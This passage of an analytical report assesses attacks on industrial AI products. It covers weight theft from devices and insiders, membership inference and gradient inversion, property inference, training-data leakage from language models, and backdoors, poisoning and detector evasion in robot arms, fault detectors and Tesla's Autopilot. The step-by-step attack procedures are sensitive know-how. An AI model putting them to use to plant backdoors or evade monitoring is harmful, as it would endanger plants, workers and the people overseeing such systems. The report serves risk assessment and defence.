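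Tesla sends the weights to this newer computer encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, while the chip's deepest keys appear to be safe. They conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". They don't report recovering a working set of weights, so the slides show that an attacker can get very near the model, but not that anyone has taken it.

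Tesla's computers are not unusually weak. Pozzobon (2023) reports experiments that used electromagnetic pulses with randomly chosen settings to take over Volkswagen and BMW control units without modifying the hardware. *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025) describes further fault attacks by the Berlin researchers, on a connected electric car.

Makers can give every device its own key, which for some purposes limits the damage if one key is stolen. For example, someone who extracts the key that identifies one car to Tesla can impersonate only that car. Separate keys protect a model less, because cameras of the same type usually contain the same weights, so a thief needs to open only one.

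Opening the camera could easily be worthwhile for a rival of the invented inspection company. Stealing the weights would save the rival 1.5 million euros, compared with 840,000 for copying the model by querying it. If three engineers, each costing 120,000 euros a year, worked on the camera for four months, the attempt would cost 170,000 euros, including 50,000 for the camera. Querying costs 70,000 and has an expected gain of 420,000, so its expected net gain is 350,000 before any penalty. Opening the camera has a higher expected net gain if its chance of success is above 35 per cent, assuming that the risk of paying damages is the same for both. Good encryption could reduce the chance to well below that level. If the camera stored its weights in an ordinary file, they would be almost unprotected, and the work might take days instead of months.

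### Inferring a model from physical signals

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the calculation it performs, so an attacker who measures them can learn about a model without reading the memory that holds it. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) already listed this among the established threats to AI on small devices.

How much the attacker recovers depends on the chip. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) measured the emissions of a simple processor of a kind used in wearables and surveillance cameras. They recovered the number of layers in a neural network, the units in each layer, the functions that connect them, and the weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a more powerful chip sold for running AI models on devices. They recovered the architecture but not the weights,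 identifying the type and settings of each layer with 99.91 per cent accuracy, even in models they had not prepared for.

Both attacks require the device itself, a probe, laboratory measuring equipment and someone skilled in analysing signals. A clone maker is unlikely to have that expertise, but a university or specialist laboratory would.

An architecture without weights is worth much less than the whole model. It could spare a rival some trial and error, which is part of the 480,000 euros of engineering in the example of copying by querying, but none of the other costs. It may not improve the surrogate much, since Oliynyk and colleagues found that a smaller network sometimes made a better copy than one with the original's architecture. For most machine builders, physical signals are therefore a minor threat to the model, unless the product uses a simple processor whose signals also reveal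 the weights. They are a greater threat to cryptographic keys, because a leaked key can unlock everything else.

### Taking files from networks and suppliers

The developers' servers hold far more than any device. Besides the full-precision weights, a thief may find the training data, the labels, the training code and records of where the model fails. A rival could use these files to retrain the model for its own camera and keep improving it. The thief needs only an ordinary computer and a way into the servers, such as a stolen password.

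Copies of the model and its training data also leave the company. A cloud provider may store the training data, a labelling contractor may receive the photographs, and the factory that assembles the cameras needs the finished model to install it. Customers who test an early version also have a copy. Mistral, a French developer of language models, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model, a leak that required no attack on Mistral's own network.

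RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how someone might steal weights. It identifies 38 attack methods and groups them into nine routes. It was written for developers of the most advanced AI models, but most of the routes also exist at a medium-sized machine builder. The examples and judgements in the table apply these routes to the inspection company.

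| Route in RAND's study | Example at the inspection company | Relevance to a medium-sized machine builder |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Malware on a developer's computer | High |
| Compromising credentials | A phishing email that obtains the password to cloud storage | High, because it takes little skill |
| Undermining the access control system | A flaw in the login or encryption software | Moderate, mostly through known flaws that nobody has patched |
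| Bypassing the main security system | A forgotten backup of the weights on an open server | High where nobody keeps track of copies |
| AI-specific attacks | Model extraction with a purchased camera | High for products that customers can query freely |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Measuring a chip's emissions, or getting files out of an isolated network | Low for servers, higher for devices |
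| Unauthorised physical access | Opening a camera, or breaking into the office | High for devices, which anyone can buy |
| Supply-chain attacks | A corrupted software library or a careless contractor | High, because small companies depend on many suppliers |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or recruiting an engineer | High |

The study also sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources they can put into a single operation.

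| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Should a medium-sized machine builder plan for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Yes |
| Professionals who take easy opportunities | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Yes |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million | Yes, though few will spend that much on one camera maker |
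| Leading state services in a standard operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million | Only if its customers or technology interest a state |
| The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion | No, it could not afford the defence |

The third tier is a sensible limit for the inspection company. A rival that expects to gain 750,000 euros from the theft would lose money on an attack that used the tier's whole budget. A criminal gang might still use that tier's skills, because it can spread the cost of its tools over many victims.

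RAND's tiers fit devices less well than servers. Its study mainly covers weights that a developer keeps in guarded data centres, where physical access is one of the harder routes, whereas a camera maker gives every customer physical access. The Berlin students spent a few hundred euros on tools, like RAND's amateurs, but they were three skilled people working for months, which puts them closer to the third tier. A camera maker that ranked attackers by budget alone would underestimate a skilled engineer with basic tools and plenty of time.

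### Insiders: the Valeo case

Insiders can bypass most of these obstacles because their employer has already given them access. In 2020 Mercedes-Benz hired the chip company Nvidia to develop driver-assistance software, and Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, was to provide ultrasonic sensors for the same project. One of Valeo's engineers moved to Nvidia in 2021 and kept working on the project. According to the undisputed facts in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he had downloaded Valeo's source code, documents and files to his personal computer and had access to them while he wrote software for Nvidia.

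Valeo discovered the theft through the engineer's mistake during a video conference, when its employees recognised the company's source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). In May 2022, German police searched his home and found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to the walls of his workspace. A German court convicted him in September 2023.

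It was much harder to establish what Nvidia had gained. Nvidia said it had removed all the engineer's contributions from its code. Valeo replied that the removal was incomplete and that Nvidia's staff could still consult the older versions. Valeo also pointed to Nvidia's rapid progress, from "disaster" failures in March 2023 to stronger performance that June. Valeo sued Nvidia twice in Germany. In the first case, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed its secrets. Valeo withdrew its allegations in the second case after a neutral expert reported.

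The US court was more receptive, ruling in August 2025 that a jury could infer from the circumstantial evidence that the stolen material had ended up in Nvidia's technology. It rejected claims based only on a second former Valeo engineer, who had once emailed himself a document for his doctoral thesis, because nothing indicated that he had used it at Nvidia. The companies settled on undisclosed terms in December 2025, a month before the trial was due to start, so no court has decided whether Nvidia used the secrets.

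The amount at stake in the case is also unclear. Valeo's lawyers claimed that Nvidia had saved "millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of dollars" in development costs (Fortune, 2023). This wide range describes Nvidia's alleged gain rather than Valeo's loss.

A machine builder would be less likely to discover the theft of weights in this way, because nobody can recognise millions of numbers by eye as programmers can recognise the names and comments in their own code. If the thief has retrained the model, the numbers will also have changed.

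### Insiders: the Google case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment alleged that he moved more than 1,000. During this period a Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to train large AI models. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

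The files described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models, including its chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They were process know-how, and no report of the case mentions weights. A competitor might take longer to exploit such files than a finished model, but they could help it train every later model.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, which the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented as theft for the benefit of China. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven convictions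 for trade-secret theft stand. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

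Ding's theft from Google was feeble and disorganised, but he still took thousands of pages. Neither he nor the Valeo engineer needed special equipment, and both copied files around the time they were preparing to work elsewhere, as Sinovel's recruit at AMSC had done. A camera maker with six AI engineers is in some ways more exposed than Google, because each engineer probably needs access to the training data, the code and the weights. An engineer who left with all three would also take the domain knowledge needed to use them.

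## What can an attacker learn about the training data?

An attacker who steals training data from a server can read every record. Someone with only the finished model, or only its answers, can sometimes work out part of what the records contained.

### What industrial training data gives away

Much of a manufacturer's training data describes its customers' production. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala et al., 2026) describes a model that predicts breakdowns of industrial presses, trained on three years of readings of current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature. A competitor could use these readings to work out how the plant sets its presses, how long they run and roughly how much the plant produces.

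| Training data | What it can reveal | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine readings | Process settings, running hours, production volumes | Rival plants |
| Inspection photographs and verdicts | Unreleased parts, defect rates | Rival plants, and buyers negotiating a price |
| Repair records | Which components fail, and how often | Rival machine makers |
| Design files and code | Dimensions, circuits, control logic | Competitors and clone makers |
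| Images and voices of workers | Who worked when, how fast and with what mistakes | Employers, or anyone trying to identify a worker |

The risk is greatest when a supplier trains one model on several customers' data, because those customers often compete and all of them can use the model. A leak may not require an attack. If a supplier trains a press controller on data from an experienced plant and sells it to that plant's rival, the controller may recommend the experienced plant's settings. The rival would then gain know-how that the first plant took years to acquire, even though the product is working as intended.

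### Membership inference: was this record in the training data?

For membership inference, the attacker must already have the record in question, such as a photograph of a casting. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen before. But some examples are easy for any model, so high confidence alone proves little. A leading attack, LiRA, therefore compares the model with others that the attacker trains:

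1. The attacker collects data similar to the original training data and trains many imitations of the model, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker notes how confident each imitation is in the record's correct label. This gives one range of scores for models that trained on the record and another for models that did not.
3. The attacker submits the record to the real model and notes its confidence.
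4. The attacker divides the likelihood of that score among models trained with the record by its likelihood among models trained without it. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

The LiRA membership inference attack requires black-box access with confidence scores, suitable data and a lot of computing power. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained 256 imitations of the target model for each test.

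The attack succeeds only if most of its positive answers are right. That depends on *m*, the share of the attacker's records that really were in the training data, as well as on the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *a*:

precision = *m* × *d* ÷ (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *a*)

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) lists an early attack that recognised 99 per cent of members (records in the training data) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-members. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy would be 98 per cent. But suppose a competitor has 10,000 photographs of castings, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag 99 members and 303 non-members, so about three out of four positive answers would be wrong. Accuracy is a misleading measure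 here, because a program that always answered "not a member" would be 99 per cent accurate without finding any members.

The table shows how precision falls as members become rarer.

| Attack and data | Half are members | 10 per cent are members | 1 per cent are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack, photographs in 100 classes | 97% | 78% | 25% |
| LiRA, photographs in ten classes | 91% | 71% | 49% |
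| LiRA, traffic signs | 57% | 33% | 26% |

The early attack had an easy target, a model that was only 20 per cent accurate on new images. For the LiRA figures, Jebreel and Sánchez attacked models that a company might sell. They had fine-tuned these from a public model, using standard measures against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). On the ten-class photographs, LiRA found only 0.084 per cent of members, or about 21 out of 25,000. Its findings also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated a test twelve times with different random starting points, fewer than 8 per cent of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all twelve.

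Starting from a public model reduced the leak and improved accuracy, which is encouraging for manufacturers, who often start that way. In *ML-DOCTOR* (2021), Liu, Wen and colleagues found that models with a higher risk of membership inference were harder to copy by querying. A maker that reduces overfitting may therefore protect its customers' data but make its own model easier to steal.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 combinations of membership inference attack and dataset. Assuming that one record in ten was in the training data, they found only 16 in which at least 95 per cent of the records flagged as members would be members. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy. Their standard suits medical records, where a claim about one patient needs to be nearly certain, but a competitor may act on a good guess. Members can also be more common than one in ten in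 industry. If a supplier serves twenty of the forty foundries in a region, half of the candidates are members.

### Identifying whole customers

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to machine readings. The researchers trained models to forecast electricity use from the hourly readings of 20 customers, then tried to tell these customers from 20 others. The best attack on single stretches of readings identified 6.66 per cent of those in the training data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. When the researchers combined the scores of all the stretches from each customer, the best attack identified 73 per cent of customers with no false alarms. Combining the scores helped because each customer had supplied almost 15,000 overlapping stretches, which each gave a little evidence.

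The paper calls these customers households, but the loads it kept are at least around a hundred times as large as a home's. Many of the customers were probably businesses, which makes the result more relevant to factories.

The 73 per cent is still a worst case, because that attacker had the candidates' own readings and trained comparison models on them. An attacker who could not train on those readings identified at most 13 per cent of customers. The researchers also measured detection at the threshold that produced no false alarms, which a real attacker could not know in advance. Leakage fell as the number of customers grew, so a service with hundreds of customers should reveal less about each than one with twenty. Johansson and colleagues list sensors on connected devices among the data that still need testing.

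Few outsiders have a plant's complete readings, but the customer that runs the plant does. If it has forbidden its supplier to train on that data, it could use this attack to check whether the supplier complied.

### Reconstruction: what did the records contain?

An attacker who has the weights can try to work backwards from the model to its inputs. Liu and colleagues describe one method, in which the attacker starts with random noise and checks how highly the model scores it for a class, such as "cracked casting". The attacker uses the weights to calculate which changes to the image would raise that score, makes them, and repeats the process until the score is high enough. This requires white-box access but no data. The result is a representative image of the class, not a particular photograph, so a competitor would learn little from a generic crack. But if a class contained only one customer's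 unreleased part, the image might show its shape.

Shared training between plants can expose exact records. In federated learning, each plant keeps its data, calculates how the shared model's weights should change, and sends only those changes to a central server. When the changes are calculated from a single record, the weights of a unit in the model's first layer change by *c* × *x*, where *x* is the input and *c* reflects the model's error. The unit's added constant changes by *c* alone, so dividing the first change by the second gives *x*. If the weight for a pressure sensor changes by 3.6 and the constant by 0.02, the reading was 180 bar.

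Plants normally process records in batches, which mixes the records' traces in the model updates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, separate these traces with a technique from error-correcting codes. Their attacker only observed the updates of an honestly trained model, but recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128. The attack also worked on tabular data, which is more like machine readings than photographs are.

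An attacker needs to see an individual plant's update to use this attack. The supplier that runs the server usually can, while the other plants typically receive only the combined model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many such results depend on simplified models or idealised training. The 2026 attack, for example, assumes that plants send an update after every batch, so plants that train on many batches before sending one would be harder targets. Federated learning reduces what a supplier sees, but a contract shouldn't promise that the supplier can learn nothing.

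### Property inference: what was the data like overall?

A competitor may care more about a plant's defect rate than about any single record. In property inference, the attacker estimates the share of training records that have some feature. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) note in *Securing AI Systems* that the MITRE ATLAS catalogue does not list this attack, so an analyst who relies only on the catalogue could miss it.

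Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested it on language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Their simplest attack needs only black-box access:

1. The attacker writes a neutral opening, such as a patient saying that they have a medical question.
2. The model completes it many times. The researchers generated 2,000 texts for each of three openings.
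3. The attacker labels each text, for example by whether the patient is a woman, and discards unclear cases.
4. The share of texts with the feature is the estimate for the training data.

The attack's error is the gap between the estimated and true shares. For the best-performing model, the average error was about one percentage point after training on whole conversations, but between 6 and 24 points after training only to produce the doctors' answers. The error was larger in the second case because patients usually reveal their sex in the question. The attack also did poorly on childbirth, which came up in 10.6 per cent of conversations, and even the best estimate was 4.6 points off.

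In industry, an attacker might similarly learn how often gearboxes fail from the texts of a maintenance assistant fine-tuned on repair reports. An inspection camera is a less promising target. Its maker deliberately collects examples of rare defects, so the share of cracked castings in the training data reveals little about any foundry's real defect rate.

A customer has an advantage over an outsider because it knows what it contributed. Suppose two foundries each supply half of the training records. One estimates that 6 per cent of all the records mention a certain fault and knows that 4 per cent of its own do, so the figure for the other foundry must be 8 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the overall estimate becomes two points in the result, so the method is rough even with two customers. With ten, it would reveal only the average of the other nine. *Alignment Defends LLMs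 from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training after fine-tuning can hide such proportions by steering the model's output towards a chosen ratio.

### Verbatim recall by language models

A language model can sometimes repeat its training texts word for word. An attacker only needs to submit prompts, often the opening of a document. But a matching text alone does not prove that the model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model may copy text from the prompt. A sound test compares the model's output for training texts with its output for similar texts outside the training data.

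*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise 0.1 to 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. Repetition is the biggest factor in memorisation, and *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that texts which appear fewer than four times in the initial training data pose no significant risk. Membership inference also does poorly on such data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports scores below 0.7 under typical training conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

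Company models are more exposed, because fine-tuning often repeats a small set of documents many times. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested this with invented documents that no model could have seen before. Before training on them, the models could complete almost none of the documents. After enough repetition, the strongest models could complete every document they had trained on, but still almost none of the documents left out of training.

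There is direct evidence that a model can leak the design files it was trained on. *VeriLeaky* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on circuit designs, including in-house ones that stood in for a company's secrets, and could regenerate protected designs. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) adds that the copies included flawless versions of industrial-grade encryption circuits, and that small hints, such as a description of a circuit's connections, made the leak worse. Anyone who builds a chip into a product knows its connections and could supply such a hint. A supplier that fine-tunes one assistant on several customers' designs should assume that one customer could obtain another's.

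None of the tests of the other three attacks used inspection photographs or readings from production machines. The nearest substitutes were traffic signs and electricity loads. Castings of one type look much alike, which could make a single photograph hard to recognise, but a rare defect might stand out. Only a test could show which effect is stronger.

### Simpler leaks: stolen files and pasted text

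Most attackers have easier ways to get this information than LiRA. An attacker using LiRA trains 256 models to find out which of the photographs they already have were in the training data, and identifies only a few. A thief with a password gets all the training photographs and their labels. A second-hand device can also hold private recordings, as the Berlin students' Tesla computer did.

Employees also give data away without meaning to. In spring 2023, Samsung's chip division allowed staff to use ChatGPT. Korean media reported that within about three weeks, employees had pasted in source code for a measurement database, code for detecting defective equipment, and the transcript of an internal meeting. Samsung limited the length of prompts, then banned generative AI tools on company devices in May.

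Such cases have since become common. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that one in five of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach through AI tools that staff used without approval. On average, breaches cost organisations that used such tools heavily $670,000 more than those that used them little or not at all.

Text that an employee pastes into an AI chat once is unlikely to reappear word for word in a later model's output. The greater danger is that the provider stores the conversation, and an intruder could steal it or a court could order its disclosure. Business contracts with AI providers often rule out training on a customer's inputs, but they don't cover employees' personal accounts.

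### Contracts, secrecy and data protection

A supplier can break a customer's contract just by training a shared model on data it was allowed to use only for that customer. If the customer objects, deleting the files won't remove what the model has learned from them. The invented inspection company would spend about 180,000 euros on computing and validation to retrain its model without one foundry's photographs, not counting any loss of accuracy or business. If process settings have reached a rival, retraining can't make them secret again.

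European data-protection law protects people, not companies, so it won't help a customer whose process settings leak. It does apply to workers' faces and voices, to passers-by in road footage, and to machine readings that a shift plan links to a named operator.

A model trained on personal data is itself subject to the GDPR unless the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that such models are not always anonymous. For a model to qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and can ask for evidence that the developer tested the model against attacks such as membership inference,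 reconstruction and verbatim recall.

The assessment covers all means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Jebreel and colleagues take the same standard from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which takes into account cost, time and available technology. By that measure, they consider LiRA too resource-intensive in most realistic settings. This supports a manufacturer's case but doesn't settle it, because other attacks need fewer resources and a model on a device may be open to white-box access.

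If the model is not anonymous, the maker needs a legal basis for distributing it and must handle requests from people who want their data erased. Theft of the weights could then be a personal-data breach, which the company would have to report to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the theft was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that handles the data on a customer's behalf must inform that customer without undue delay.

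A casting camera trained on photographs without people raises none of these problems. A driver-assistance camera has to be tested more thoroughly, because its training footage shows faces and number plates and anyone can buy the device. A maintenance assistant fine-tuned repeatedly on transcripts of workers' spoken reports would be the hardest to defend, because it might repeat a named worker's words to another customer.

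## What does an attacker gain by manipulating a model?

An attacker who manipulates a model makes the product give wrong answers and benefits from them. Copying a model, or working out what it was trained on, leaves the product working as before. The gain from manipulation can take at least five forms, which appeal to different attackers.

| Gain | Example | Who might want it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
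| Passing bad parts as good | The inspection camera accepts a cracked casting | Suppliers who earn money per accepted part, staff with an urgent delivery | The part may fail later, and the customer can trace it |
| Hiding wear until a machine fails | The maintenance service reports a worn bearing as healthy | Sellers of used machines, states that want to sabotage a plant | Staff may hear or feel the fault |
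| Wasting material through false alarms | The camera rejects sound castings | Competitors, angry employees | The plant soon switches the camera off |
| Causing an accident | A car steers into oncoming traffic | States, or someone who wants to harm a particular person | Severe penalties and little profit |
| Extorting the maker | A criminal threatens to use or publish a hidden fault | Criminals | The maker has to believe the threat |

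Passing bad parts as good may earn the attacker very little. Suppose a supplier delivers 200,000 castings a year at 10 euros each, and the customer's camera rejects 2 per cent of them. Disguising half of the rejects would earn the supplier an extra 20,000 euros a year, although one disguised casting in a failed brake could cost the customer millions. That gain is less than the 70,000 euros that a rival of the invented inspection company would spend trying to copy its model by querying. The supplier would attack the model only if it found a cheaper way, or if many of its customers used the same camera.

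An extortionist may not need a working attack. They could claim to have planted a backdoor and send a video of a cracked casting passing inspection. The maker would struggle to disprove the claim because it would not know which trigger to test for.

### The access each attack requires

An evasion attack requires control over an input. A casting supplier could apply a matt coating to a crack so that the crack looks like a harmless mould line under the camera's lamp. The supplier does not need access to the camera, but without a copy of the model it has to guess which coating will work.

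To poison a model, an attacker needs influence over its training data. A repair contractor could record worn bearings as "no fault found", and the retrained maintenance model would learn to warn of wear later. The contractor needs no access to the model, and the damage spreads to every customer who receives the new version. That reach helps explain why practitioners in an earlier survey feared poisoning more than any other attack on a model.

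A backdoor usually requires both kinds of access. An attacker could add training records that label a machine "healthy" whenever its motor speed changes in a particular brief, unusual way. The trained model would then report any machine that produced the same change as healthy, however worn it was. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model instead of its data, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to build on. A manufacturer that starts from a public model is exposed to this attack even if it guards its own data well.

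### Backdoors in robot arms and fault detectors

The recent experiment closest to camera inspection used two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control the arms, using camera images and recordings of a person steering them. They added an ordinary workshop object to the background of five recordings, a tenth of the total, and changed the movement in each so that the arm would fail at its task, for instance by dropping a screw.

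Each arm was tested on sorting and on packing, with ten runs per test. Without the object in view, the arms completed eight to ten runs in each test. With it in view, the attack worked in eight to ten. The paper gives no success rate for an unpoisoned model, so the poisoning may have reduced performance somewhat. A monitor that checks only speeds and forces would miss the attack, because dropping a screw is well within the arm's safe limits.

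Retraining on extra clean recordings hardly helped, and the attack still worked in three or four out of five runs of the sorting test. A filter that erased suspicious objects from the background let the arm complete all five runs. But Zhang and colleagues concede that an attacker could avoid the filter by placing the trigger on the workpiece, which is where a casting supplier would put it.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a fault detector for a simulated power grid. They trained a second model to make tiny changes to the readings that would cause the detector to report a fault as normal operation. The attack worked when 10 per cent of the training data contained such changes, and grew stronger as the share rose. On unaltered data, the detector with the backdoor was 84 per cent accurate, compared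 with 87 per cent for one without it. A maker could easily mistake that gap for ordinary variation between training runs.

In a maintenance service with ten customers of equal size, each customer supplies 10 per cent of the data and can alter its own machines' readings. However, the attacker in this experiment could also take part in the training, which a customer normally can't. Jean and Kuniyilh point out that a backdoor could also cause false alarms or make the model identify the wrong component as faulty, so that technicians replace a healthy part while the faulty one keeps running.

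### Rehearsing on a stolen copy

An attacker who has a copy of the model can rehearse on it in private. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a strict version of this, in which the attacker has full access to a surrogate and prepares the attack without sending the original a single query. For an inspection camera, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. The attacker steals the weights or trains a surrogate.
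2. The attacker uses the copy's weights to calculate which small changes to an image would turn "defective" into "good".
3. The attacker keeps the changes that still work when the light and angle vary, and that paint or a file could produce on a real casting.
4. The attacker tries the best of them on the original.

An attacker with stolen weights takes fairly little risk in the last step, because the copy and the original give the same answer to the same image. The main uncertainty is whether the attacker's lamp and lens match those on the production line. An attack developed on a surrogate works only if the original model makes the same mistake as the surrogate. This happened in Bosch's tests but seldom in those of Oliynyk and colleagues.

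An attacker can't easily tell in advance which surrogate will work. *Defense That Attacks* argues that models trained to resist manipulation produce attacks that transfer better, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a surrogate's resistance did not predict how well its attacks transferred. The second study ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted attack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these to attack the other classifiers with nine methods. A supplier may therefore need to try an attack on the real camera, but one failed trial carries little risk because cracked castings are expected among the rejects.

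Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They built a test plant in which a Siemens controller runs the mixing of liquids. Their attack software learned by trial and error when to delay valve commands to wear out the valves sooner and make the mixture less accurate. They used five types of neural network to detect intrusions. The table shows how far the attack reduced the networks' recall, the share of attacks they detected.

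| What the attacker knew about the detector | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box) | 17 to 28 per cent |
| Some details | 29 to 69 per cent |
| Everything (white-box) | Up to 99.95 per cent |

Stealing the detector could move an attacker from the first row of this table to the last. In all three cases, though, the attacker already had a foothold between the controller and the valves. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit slow processes such as mixing and filtering. In fast motion control, even a delay of milliseconds could reveal the attack.

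White-box access does not guarantee success either. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system that detects deliberate radio interference in factory wireless networks by running several checks on each signal. In the worst case, attackers with white-box access got 2.3 per cent of their signals classified as harmless. A further check caught three quarters of these, which left 0.57 per cent. The attacker has to get past every check with the same change to the signal, and a change that gets past one check can make the signal easier for another to detect.

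### Tencent's tests on a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known manipulation of a product on sale, in tests on a Model S running 2018 software. The researchers had full control of the car's driver-assistance computer and used it to feed in images and read the results.

They first attacked the model that switches on the wipers. It estimates from a camera image how likely it is that the windscreen is wet. Training a surrogate was impractical because each trial on the car took at least a second, so they started with 50 random noise patterns and improved them over several rounds. The best pattern raised the model's estimate from 1 to 82 per cent, although a person could hardly see the difference. A specially generated picture on a television in front of the car also started the wipers.

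The lane tests were more worrying. The researchers could hide a lane marking only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. They suspected that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and covered lines, making it good at recognising a lane from fragments, so they tried to create a false lane instead. They stuck a few small stickers on the road at a junction. The car followed them as a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

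Anyone could repeat the sticker attack without access to the victim's car. The researchers needed access to a car only to prepare the attack, and they used one in their own possession. If anyone can buy a product, an attacker can therefore buy one and prepare on it without stealing its model.

Tesla dismissed both camera attacks as unrealistic in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the work. It argued that a driver can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so, and said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. Relying on the driver is reasonable for a system that assists an attentive driver, but it would not protect a car that drives itself.

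### Is it easier to attack something else?

In a third test, Tencent's researchers steered the car with a gamepad by breaking into its computer and sending false steering commands. They did not need to fool a model. A general objection to worrying about manipulated models is that an attacker who can alter the sensor, the controller or the part itself may, as here, have an easier way to get the same result.

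*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tests 11 detectors on sensor recordings altered as an attacker might alter them. The recordings came from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. Each detector was set to raise false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of normal readings, a limit of about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The table gives the share of altered moments that the best detector of each type flagged.

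| Manipulation | Statistical methods, real plant | Neural networks, real plant | Statistical methods, simulator | Neural networks, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Artificial swings in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replaying old readings defeated every type of detector in both plants. The replayed readings look normal because they were normal when first recorded. The attacker has to be able to replace the sensor data, but doesn't need to steal the detector or know anything about it. The results in the other rows are less clear-cut, because a detector that flags 12 per cent of the altered moments may still alert the operators. Blakely also worked with recordings and did not test whether anyone could make these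 changes on a running plant.

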